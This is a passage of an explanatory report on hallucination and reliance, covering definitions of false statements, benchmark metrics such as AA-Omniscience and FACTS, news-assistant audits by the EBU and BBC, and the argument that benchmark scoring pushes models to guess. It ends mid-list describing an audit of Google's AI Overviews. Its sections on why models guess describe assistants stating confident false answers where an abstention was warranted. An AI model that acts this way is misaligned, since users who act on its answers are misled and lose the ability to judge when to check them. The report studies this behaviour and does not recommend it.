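# How often language models state falsehoods, and how people with different levels of education rely on them

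## What counts as a false statement and as reliance

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about health, law, news, schoolwork and many other subjects. Some of the replies are false, and the false ones are often as fluent as the rest. The harm they cause depends partly on the model and partly on its users, who differ in how often they ask questions, how often they check the replies and how readily they believe them. Formal education might explain these differences, and researchers have begun to test whether it does.

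Suppose a woman asks a chatbot when applications for a home-heating grant close. The last day in the agency's official notice is Wednesday, but the chatbot answers Friday.

Four things have to happen for an applicant to lose a grant because of a language model's answer about the deadline. The answer has to be false, and here the model wrongly says Friday. She has to see the answer, which she won't if she never asks or if she skips the paragraph containing the date. She has to accept Friday as the deadline without checking the agency's website. And she has to act on it, by leaving the form until Thursday evening.

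Each of these steps has its own rate, and each requires a different kind of study. To learn what share of answers is false, researchers either ask a model a fixed set of questions with known answers (a benchmark) or judge the replies of a product as the public uses it (an audit). Surveys and usage records show how many answers people receive. To learn how often people adopt a wrong answer, researchers show participants wrong answers in experiments and record what the participants do next. Evidence about how people act on wrong answers comes largely from court files, medical case reports and similar records of things that went wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a way of recording users' impressions, argues that researchers have become precise about how often models err but have left largely unmeasured how users perceive the errors.

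### Kinds of error

An answer about the grant could go wrong in several ways, and not all of them involve a false sentence.

| Kind of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | The facts contradict it | "Applications close on Friday" |
| Unsupported claim | The source does not back it, though it may be true | "Most applicants hear back within a month", with a link to a notice that contains no waiting times |
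| Outdated claim | It used to be true | "Applications close on 30 June", which was last year's date |
| Misleading omission | Every sentence is true, but a missing fact changes what the reader should do | The right date, without the rule that applicants must register two days earlier |
| Wrong citation | The reference does not exist or does not belong to the claim | The right date, with a link to the notice for another grant |

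Whether a statement is true is a separate question from whether its cited source supports it. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, collected real errors by AI assistants in their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). In one, Microsoft's Copilot gave NATO's membership as 30 countries and cited a 2023 news story, which it represented accurately. The claim was still false, because Sweden had since joined and NATO had 32 members.

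A claim can also lack support without being false, and researchers differ on whether to count such a claim as an error. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, test systems that look up passages of law before they answer. They report two rates for the same answers, one that includes every claim the evidence doesn't support and one that includes only the claims it contradicts.

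A model can state an outdated claim without making anything up, so "false statement" should be kept separate from "hallucination", the usual name for a plausible claim that a model makes up. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) identifies hallucinations by comparing an answer with the model's training text and whatever the user supplied. It describes a model whose training text ends in September 2023. When a user later asks for the latest Summer Olympics, the model answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it is not a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training text. A true statement can also be a hallucination. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document puts them, the answer "Paris" is true of the world but is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

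Medical guidelines change every few years. When Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked a model's claims against European heart guidelines, they counted mismatches between editions of a guideline separately from true hallucinations. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a narrower definition of hallucination that covers only errors a model states with confidence. Under their definition, "I am not sure, but maybe Friday" is not a hallucination, even if Friday is wrong.

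Because these definitions differ so much, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) rightly cautions that comparing scores across hallucination benchmarks partly means comparing definitions. The woman with the grant form misses the deadline whether the model invented Friday or took it from an old notice. "False statement" therefore covers any claim that the facts contradict, whatever produced it. It does not cover abstention, in which a model declines to answer or says that it does not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute many errors to models guessing instead of abstaining.

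Omissions are harder to count than false claims. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies AI-written notes of medical consultations, where an omission is something that the consultation established but the note fails to record. A grader who checks a note sentence by sentence can mark every sentence correct and still miss an omission. To catch it, the grader needs a list of what the note should contain. Omissions can injure people too, and *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety test of medical advice from AI, counts harm from what the advice leaves out as well as from its errors.

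A wrong citation may name the wrong source or one that does not exist. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, has a category for claims that a model attributes to the wrong book, verse or hadith (a report of the words or deeds of Muhammad). The broadcasters' toolkit describes a case in which ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". There is no such article, and the EU has no official policy of that name. A wrong citation for a true claim does not mislead readers about the claim, but it prevents them from using the cited source to check it.

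### Claims and whole answers

An error rate means little until one knows what the researchers counted. Take a long answer with 20 separate claims, each of which has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are true is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

So if one in fifty of a model's claims is false, about one in three of its answers contains at least one false claim. For 95% of answers of this length to contain no false claims, about 99.7% of the claims would have to be true.

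Treating errors as independent is a simplification. A model that gets the year of an election wrong may well get the winner wrong too, and *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a test of AI tools on questions about documents, reports that errors tend to cluster within an answer. If 2% of claims are false, a thousand answers of 20 claims each contain 400 false claims. If these fall independently, about 330 answers contain at least one. If they always come in fours, 100 answers do. At the extremes, they could make up every claim in 20 answers or appear once each in 400. An error rate of 2% per claim is therefore compatible with errors in anything from 2% to 40% of answers, and converting one rate into the other requires knowing how the errors cluster. Das and colleagues deal with this by reporting the error rate per claim, the error rate per answer and the number of faulty claims in each answer.

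Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error, even when accuracy per claim is the same. Neither rate distinguishes an error in the date the woman asked for from an error in a remark about the agency's history.

### Trust, reliance and acceptance

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. Surveys about AI define trust more narrowly, as a person's stated belief that AI information is accurate. People rely on a system when they adopt its answer or act on it, whatever they think of the system.

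Relying on an AI is often sensible because many of its answers are right. Overreliance means adopting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. The acceptance rate measures overreliance as the share of wrong AI answers that people adopt, out of all the wrong ones they see.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, object to measuring reliance only by how often people agree with the AI, because that count can be the same for people who rely on it differently. They want researchers to measure whether people can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Suppose two participants each see 20 AI answers, 15 right and 5 wrong. The first adopts 12 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones. She has underrelied on 3 right answers, and her acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers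 she adopted, is 60%. The second adopts all 15 right answers and none of the wrong ones, so his acceptance rate is zero. Both have agreed with the AI 15 times out of 20.

Even the acceptance rate is an imperfect measure of reliance, because people may already hold an opinion before they consult a machine. If the woman already thought the deadline was Friday, she did not get that belief from the chatbot. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review therefore have participants answer alone, look at the AI's advice and then answer again. Researchers still disagree over how to classify someone who starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it. The older approach is to count this as overreliance, while a newer one is to exclude the case because the advice did not change the person's answer.

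Experiments that don't record an initial answer cannot show whether participants adopted the AI's answer or would have given it anyway. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), for example, records whether a participant's final answer matches the AI's. It uses questions with two possible answers, selected because fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got them right unaided. Participants who ignored the AI would probably choose the wrong option more than half the time, and they would be counted as agreeing with the AI whenever it was also wrong. This is less of a problem for comparisons between versions of an AI answer than for raw percentages, which need more careful interpretation.

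Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting, but they may not show whether a user believed an answer or checked it elsewhere. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, sort a user's reply to an AI answer into accepting, checking and challenging. For example, "Where does it say that?" is checking, and "The notice says Monday" is challenging. A reply counts as accepting if the user carries on without visible objection, even though she may have opened the agency's website in another window or disbelieved the answer without saying so.

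Surveys about trust are an even less direct measure of behaviour. Respondents rate AI information in general, whereas adopting an answer is a decision about one claim, and the stakes and the effort of checking vary between claims. Attitudes and behaviour can differ in either direction. Raees and Papangelis note that people may think highly of a system because it agrees with them, and that people who distrust a system may have to use it anyway. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study of students, attributes the gap to doubts about competence, which lower trust in AI, and to social considerations, such as the barriers to approaching a human expert, which push students towards using it.

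Researchers can narrow the gap by asking about trust closer to the decision. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) has participants rate their trust after one problem and tests whether the rating predicts a switch to the AI's answer on the next. A national survey can't do this because it doesn't observe respondents' later decisions. However its questions are worded, people also can't report that they accepted a false answer unless they have since learned it was false.

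### Education and the traits near it

"Education level" means different things in different studies. In most surveys it is the highest degree a person holds or the number of years they spent in school. Studies of students may use their course or family background. Some tests of models involve no real users. Instead, researchers describe a user in the request, for example as a school-leaver or a professor, and compare the answers. Das and colleagues similarly use questions written for a legal expert, a civil officer or an ordinary citizen. Such comparisons can show whether a system answers some kinds of users less accurately, but not how those users would read the answers.

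Schooling also overlaps with other traits without being the same as any of them:

- AI literacy is knowledge of what these systems can do and how they fail, including the fact that a chatbot can invent a reference.
- Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information.
- Subject knowledge is what a person already knows about the matter in question.
- Reasoning ability is skill at drawing conclusions and spotting contradictions, and researchers usually measure it with test problems.

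A plumber without a degree may catch an error about boilers that a historian would accept, and the historian may never have heard that chatbots invent references. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) therefore treats AI literacy as a separate variable from trust in its analysis of reliance. Raees and Papangelis recommend recording education and literacy, but put more weight on expertise in the subject.

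Many of these measures depend on self-reports, which can be inaccurate. In interviews before their experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues grouped 16 volunteers by how well they said they knew language models and how much they said they used them, then had to move two to another group because the experience they described did not fit. A degree is easier to verify, but it is correlated with age, income, occupation and often first language. If graduates accept fewer wrong answers, the reason may be their schooling or any of these other factors.

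### From answers to false beliefs

The steps from answer to belief combine into a simple product:

false beliefs adopted = answers received × share false × acceptance rate

In an invented example, a graduate receives 300 answers a year from a language model, of which 5% are false, and believes 40% of the false ones. She acquires 6 false beliefs that year. Someone who left school early receives 100 answers, of which 5% are also false, and believes 50% of the false ones, so he acquires 2.5. The graduate is more careful but acquires more false beliefs because she asks three times as often. An experiment that measured only acceptance would not show this, nor would a survey that measured only use.

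All the terms have to refer to the same unit. If "share false" means the share of answers with at least one false claim, the acceptance rate must measure how often people accept that claim. An experiment in which participants accept or reject a one-line answer does not measure that.

The rate of false answers and the rate at which people accept them may not be independent. *First, do NOHARM* raises the possibility that high accuracy makes the remaining errors easier to accept, because people stop looking for them. If the share of false answers fell from 10% to 5% while acceptance of them rose from 40% to 60%, the number of false beliefs per hundred answers would drop from 4 to 3, rather than to 2 as it would if acceptance stayed at 40%. Multiplying average rates for a whole population can also mislead if the heaviest users are the most credulous.

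Multiplying the rate of false statements by the rate of reliance gives how often people believe a falsehood, but not how often that belief harms them. A woman who wrongly believes that a form is due on Friday loses nothing if she happens to send it on Tuesday, before the real deadline.

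## False answers on test questions with known answers

The simplest benchmarks for false answers use questions with one short, settled answer. In a closed-book test, the model has no web search or documents, so it has to answer from what it learned in training. Graders mark most replies as right, wrong or an abstention, and a few as partly right.

One test question asks for the heating value of coal coke, a fuel, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use this question to explain how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, grades replies. "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the reply counts as no attempt.

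The original AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. A program generated them from authoritative publications and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Before each question, the model is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades the reply. Jackson and colleagues tried four graders and kept the one whose grades were closest to those of human graders.

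OpenAI released SimpleQA, an older closed-book test, in late 2024. It overrepresented certain topics and question formats, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) replaces it with a filtered and partly rewritten set of 1,000 questions. When the new set came out, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on it than the more recent GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

Google DeepMind's test suite, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), has four parts: closed-book questions, questions with web search, questions about images, and questions about a supplied document. The closed-book questions were selected from those that interest many users, keeping only the ones that are hard for models. Every answer must appear in Wikipedia. Since models were almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to recall the fact, rather than that the fact was missing from its training data. Each question either concerns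 a fact that doesn't change or includes a date ("Who was the US president in 1995?"), so the answer key does not go out of date.

### Tests with a search engine or a document

A model with a search engine can answer questions about facts it never learned, but it has to find the right source and read it correctly. In tests that supply a document, the grader checks the answer only against that document, so these tests count unsupported claims rather than false ones.

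*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which models write long answers based on a document in the request. According to a review, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the test has 1,719 examples, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, or more than 20,000 words. Three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, judge first whether the answer does what the user asked and then whether the document supports it. Without the first check, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the early results cited in the review with 83.6%, so roughly one in six of its answers did not pass.

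The same model does far better on a test by the company Vectara, which asks models to summarize documents and counts the summaries that contain claims the document does not support. In October 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7%, and only one model did better, at 0.6%, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. The FACTS test also supplies a document and looks for unsupported claims, but the model's failure rate there was 16%. Summarizing a text is easier than answering a detailed request about a long one, and FACTS also fails answers that don't meet the request. Vectara has since moved to a new set of documents, and CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) lists many recent models as still untested on it in May 2026, so the 2025 percentages don't show how current models compare.

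### What a hallucination rate divides by

Most of the confusion about closed-book scores comes from the denominator. For a test with *c* correct answers, *p* partly correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions, Artificial Analysis defines

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

Correct answers do not appear in the denominator. The rate gives the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, which shows how it behaves when it doesn't know. To find how often it is wrong overall, one needs the wrong-answer share:

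wrong-answer share = i / (c + p + i + a).

On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for Claude Fable 5.1, then a new model from Anthropic. The model got 67.2% of the questions right and attempted 93.4% of them. Its hallucination rate, 72.6%, is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right. Out of every 1,000 questions, it got 672 right. Of the other 328, it got 238 wrong and 24 partly right, and it abstained on 66.

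The wrong-answer share is therefore about 24%. Of the 934 answers the model gave, 238 were wrong, or about 25%. Reading the 72.6% as the share of its answers that are false would overstate that share by a factor of about three.

The company's main score, the index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and an abstention counts as zero. The same announcement gives figures for the previous model, Claude Fable 5, and the wrong answers below are calculated from them in the same way.

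| Out of 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 654 | 672 |
| Wrong answers | 220 | 238 |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Index (right minus wrong, in %) | 43 | 43 |

Fable 5.1 gave 18 more right answers than Fable 5, but also 18 more wrong ones. These cancel out in the index, so whether Fable 5.1 is an improvement depends on the measure.

The rankings differ even more when more models are compared. In a listing of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from before the company revised the test in October 2026, a different model led on each measure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best index, 44, and Fable 5.1 had the most right answers. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, presumably because this tiny model declined to answer nearly everything. GPT-6 Astra answered at most about 21% of the questions wrongly, compared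 with 24% for Fable 5.1. This estimate is based on GPT-6 Astra's index and its accuracy, which was at most 65% because Claude models held the top three places on accuracy and the third of them had 65%.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gets better. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 25%. It then learns the answers to 20 of the 30 questions it abstained on. Its rate is now 10 out of 20, or 50%, although it gives the same 10 wrong answers as before. The wrong-answer share stays at 10%, which makes it the better number for estimating how many falsehoods reach people.

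### Scores in December 2026

The current version of the test has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that models had largely mastered, removed 600 that it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models score lower on the new version.

As of early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at its highest effort setting, which lets it reason longest before answering. It gets 79% of questions right and has a net score of 67. The net score, formerly called the index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answers about 12% of questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

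Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so they are wrong on at most about 4% of all the questions, whatever their accuracy. Fable 5.2, at various effort settings, has the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so the Gemini models score no higher than 64. Since they give so few wrong answers, they must get at most about two-thirds of the questions right and leave about a third or more without a full answer. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly but also gives at least about three times as many false answers. Gemini is the better choice for someone who will look up whatever the model declines to answer. A person who won't look anything up gets more facts from Fable but also more falsehoods.

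A year earlier the scores were much worse. When Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the most right answers, at 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it was wrong on about half of all the questions. Later that month Gemini 3 Pro took the lead despite a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* later listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 33, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same version of the test.

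Most of this improvement came from models knowing more. The best accuracy rose from 39% to 57% and then 67%, while some of the leading models still guessed at most of what they didn't know. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the gain mainly to accuracy and noted that, among models with downloadable weights, larger ones tend to be more accurate. GPT-6 Astra was an exception, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 9 September that the model's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

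### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation for this guessing, with one part for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, and a model can't work out a birthday that it has hardly seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The bound goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), whose title is stronger than the later paper's conclusion. False answers come from a model that imitates text well but has not learned when to decline to answer. They are not inevitable because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors.

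The second stage of training ought to teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models prevents this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If two models have learned the same facts, one that always guesses when unsure will score higher on these tests than one that abstains, because some guesses will be right. Developers who select models by these scores therefore favor guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rules might still score an abstention below a passable answer that contained a made-up claim.

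Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model that has confidence *p* in its answer, meaning that the answer has a probability *p* of being right, can expect to score

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

by giving it. Answering pays if this is more than 0, the score for abstaining. That requires p > k(1 − p), and collecting the terms in *p* gives

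p > k / (1 + k).

To make answering pay only above some chosen confidence *t*, the examiner sets k / (1 + k) equal to *t* and solves for *k*:

k = t / (1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer must be 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 9 points for 90%. If there is no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making.

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a model that is 60% confident that grant applications close on Friday should give that answer, because its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should refer the applicant to the official notice instead.

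The size of the penalty also determines which model scores higher. The scores below are for the same two Claude models and the same answers to 1,000 questions, under four penalties and with no points for partly right answers.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 654 | 672 | 0 |
| 1 | 434 | 434 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −42 | 0 |
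| 9 | −1,326 | −1,470 | 0 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, as on most benchmarks, the newer model scores higher. At a penalty of 1, which AA-Omniscience uses, the two models tie. At a penalty of 3 or more, the older model scores higher, and both score below a model that never answers. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the models weren't told about these penalties and might have abstained more if they had been. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty written into the instructions for this reason. AA-Omniscience's instructions state that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not by how much.

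### Does the explanation hold up?

The mathematics is simple and correct, but it shows only that guessing raises a model's expected score on most tests. It doesn't show that this is why models guess, and Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under different scoring rules to find out. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats their argument and adds another possible cause. Developers also train models on ratings of their replies, and if long, confident answers get higher ratings, models will learn to produce them however the benchmarks are scored.

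One result from AA-Omniscience fits the explanation that models learn in training that a blank answer earns nothing. In November 2025, 35 of the 36 models attempted at least 65% of the questions, even though they were told to answer only when confident and most got far fewer than 65% right. This also means that telling models to answer only when confident does little to undo the habit of guessing.

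The large differences between models are harder to explain by grading that rewards guessing. All developers face much the same popular benchmarks, yet in 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92% and the two Gemini models had rates of 4% (on different versions of the test). OpenAI nearly halved its rate from one model to the next while most of the field's tests still gave no credit for abstaining. The incentive to guess is probably real, but a developer can evidently build a more cautious model before others change how they grade.

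Small models can become more cautious as well. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines why models answer when they should abstain, and tests an adjustment at varying strengths on ten small open models. At moderate strength, all ten made this mistake less often, but the size of the drop varied widely. The rate fell from 38% to 15% in one version of Alibaba's Qwen, and only from 43% to 41% in one version of Google's Gemma. At extreme strength, most of the models returned to roughly their original rates.

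A penalty for wrong answers works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time will still answer when the confidence threshold is 75%, and will lose points. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right. If so, better scoring has to be combined with training that makes their confidence match their accuracy, although scoring that penalizes overconfidence is also one way to do this.

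Penalties for false answers can also reward too much caution. A model that abstained on every question would have had an index of 0 in November 2025, ranking fourth out of 36, though nobody would use it. A test that rewards caution therefore has to report accuracy as well. Artificial Analysis now includes both in its overall ranking of models, giving a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to how often a model avoids a false statement when it doesn't know the answer. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues proposed, which was to count abstention in the main rankings and not only in specialist tests of hallucination.

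Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A date that is off by a day counts as the same error as one that is off by a decade. There is also no category for a vague but true reply, such as "sometime in autumn" to a question about a birthday, which may be the most honest answer a model can give. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model whose search finds nothing useful still gains by guessing if wrong answers aren't penalized.

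### What the scores leave out

The questions on these tests are deliberately much harder than the ones people usually ask. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of 10,000 everyday questions, and a test-maker keeps the 500 it got wrong and 500 of the others. The same model is wrong on half of the resulting 1,000 questions. AA-Omniscience and the closed-book part of FACTS both select questions in roughly this way, using several models. So the 12% for Fable 5.2 is its wrong-answer share on specialist questions picked because models struggled with them, and its rate on everyday factual questions should be lower.

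Test-makers have to keep choosing harder questions because models keep improving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now take only months to master tests that their makers expected to stay difficult for years. When Artificial Analysis removed the easier questions in October 2026, most models' scores fell immediately, although the models had not changed. Scores from the old and new versions of the test therefore can't be compared directly.

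Answer keys contain mistakes, and these matter more as models improve. If 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer will appear to be wrong 2% of the time. Mistakes in the key hardly affect a comparison between models that miss 12% and 24% of the questions, but they could account for more than half of the apparent errors of a model that misses fewer than 4%. Graders also make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that models used as graders sometimes accept a wrong answer that sounds plausible.

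A model may also have seen the test questions in training and memorized the answers. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing scores on its published questions with scores on its private ones. Across 86 models, scores on the published questions were an average of 0.2 points lower, so memorization does not seem to be inflating the results.

The scores are fairly good for comparing models on the same questions, especially how each one responds when it lacks the answer. The comparison can vary by subject. In the first round of AA-Omniscience, models from three different companies led in the six fields, so the most reliable model for law was not necessarily the most reliable for medicine. General ability is also a poor guide to reliability. Jackson and colleagues found that some models with strong results on reasoning and coding tests, such as MiniMax M2, did badly on the index because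 they guessed so much.

Each question on a closed-book test also calls for a single name, date or number, whereas a chatbot's reply in everyday use may contain 20 claims, any of which could be false. The model taking the test can't search the web, while many chatbots search before they answer. Searching may correct a date the model would otherwise get wrong, or it may turn up an outdated page, such as last year's notice. So neither the 12% for Fable 5.2 nor the 4% for the Gemini models is the chance that a chatbot will give the wrong day to the woman who asks about the heating grant.

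## False answers in the AI products people use

The woman who asks about the heating grant is using a product built on a language model. The product may search the web before it answers, add instructions she never sees, and run a weaker model for people who don't pay. Audits of such products from 2025 and 2026 found something wrong in anywhere from about 5% to 81% of answers. Much of that spread comes from what each auditor chose to count.

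### News answers and the 45% figure

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and free Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organizers did not pick them for difficulty.

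Then 271 journalists from the broadcasters judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, editorializing (adding a slant that the source lacks) and context. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant accuracy issue was an error that could materially mislead the reader.

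The best-known result is that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing issues were the most common, at 31%, which includes answers with no direct link to any source. Significant accuracy issues, including misquotation, affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%. The journalists therefore found a significant issue but no significant inaccuracy in 25% of all answers, more than half of the faulty ones. An answer that gave the right number of host countries for the 2026 World Cup but no link would be in this group.

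Accounts of the findings dropped the distinction. Business analyst Josh Bersin made the mistake in the title of his post, *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025). Above the Law told lawyers in *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025) that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time". The EBU is partly to blame, because it announced on its own web page that AI "routinely misrepresents news content" just before giving the figures.

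Readers can use the counts for each assistant in the study's appendix to calculate how often the journalists found a serious factual error, excluding misquotations.

| Assistant | Serious factual error | Serious sourcing problem | Any serious issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18% | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 15% | 30% |
| Gemini | 14% | 72% | 76% |

Gemini was by far the worst of the four assistants on the headline measure, largely because of its sourcing, but it had the fewest serious factual errors. Without Gemini, the 45% would fall to about 34%. Across all four, 17% of answers had a serious factual error, 31% had only minor ones and 50% had none. The journalists could not decide about the rest.

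Many of the errors were out-of-date facts. Pope Francis died in April 2025, yet in late May three of the assistants still named him as pope, and Copilot did so in a reply that also gave the date of his death. Asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Results also varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of the answers about the World Cup's hosts had a significant issue, compared with 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

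Some features of the test may have made the assistants look worse than they are in daily use. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which ordinary users don't add. The broadcasters are also in a dispute with AI companies over the use of their content, although the journalists didn't know which assistant's answers they were judging. Other features favored the assistants. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test. Project teams also rechecked every significant issue journalists reported, which removes false alarms but doesn't find errors the journalists missed.

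Abstention, which makes a large difference to scores on closed-book tests, was rare among the assistants. They refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions, a total that includes local questions added by some of the broadcasters. The EBU points to a similar trend in tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Chatbots in those tests declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had begun to search the web. NewsGuard thought this change was one reason they were giving more false information about the news.

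The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. Among the answers the BBC judged, the share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The BBC judged 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, so chance could plausibly explain the drop in accuracy problems but not the drop in issues overall. The organizers also had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer were about breaking stories, which assistants handle badly. On the other hand, the first round mostly used paid versions of the assistants and the second used free ones.

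Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit from before the US midterm elections of November 2026, gives newer figures for news. About 30% of answers had at least one verifiable factual error, however small, such as a wrong date or attribution. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The nearest equivalent in the broadcasters' audit is 48%, the share of answers with a factual error of any size. The two audits used different questions, judges and products, so better models may explain only part of the difference.

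Readers can't tell whether a chatbot's answer is true from the quality of the sources it links to. In NewsBench, Claude had the best sources of the four chatbots, but more than four in ten of its answers contained a false claim. In the broadcasters' audit, Gemini had the worst sourcing but the fewest serious factual errors.

### Right answers with weak support

Google places a summary written by AI, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. People see these summaries without deciding to consult a chatbot. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, measured how often they are right and how often their citations support them. The test worked as follows:

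1. A program typed the questions from SimpleQA, the closed-book test by OpenAI, into Google. There are just over 4,000 of them. If no AI Overview appeared, the program tried again several times.
2. The program took a screenshot of each overview, and a text-recognition model turned the image into text.
3. The program opened the cited web pages and copied the exact passages that the overview's links pointed to.
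4. GPT-5 compared the overview with the known answer and judged whether it was correct.
5. HallOumi++, a model that Oumi built for checking claims, judged whether the cited passages supported each sentence.

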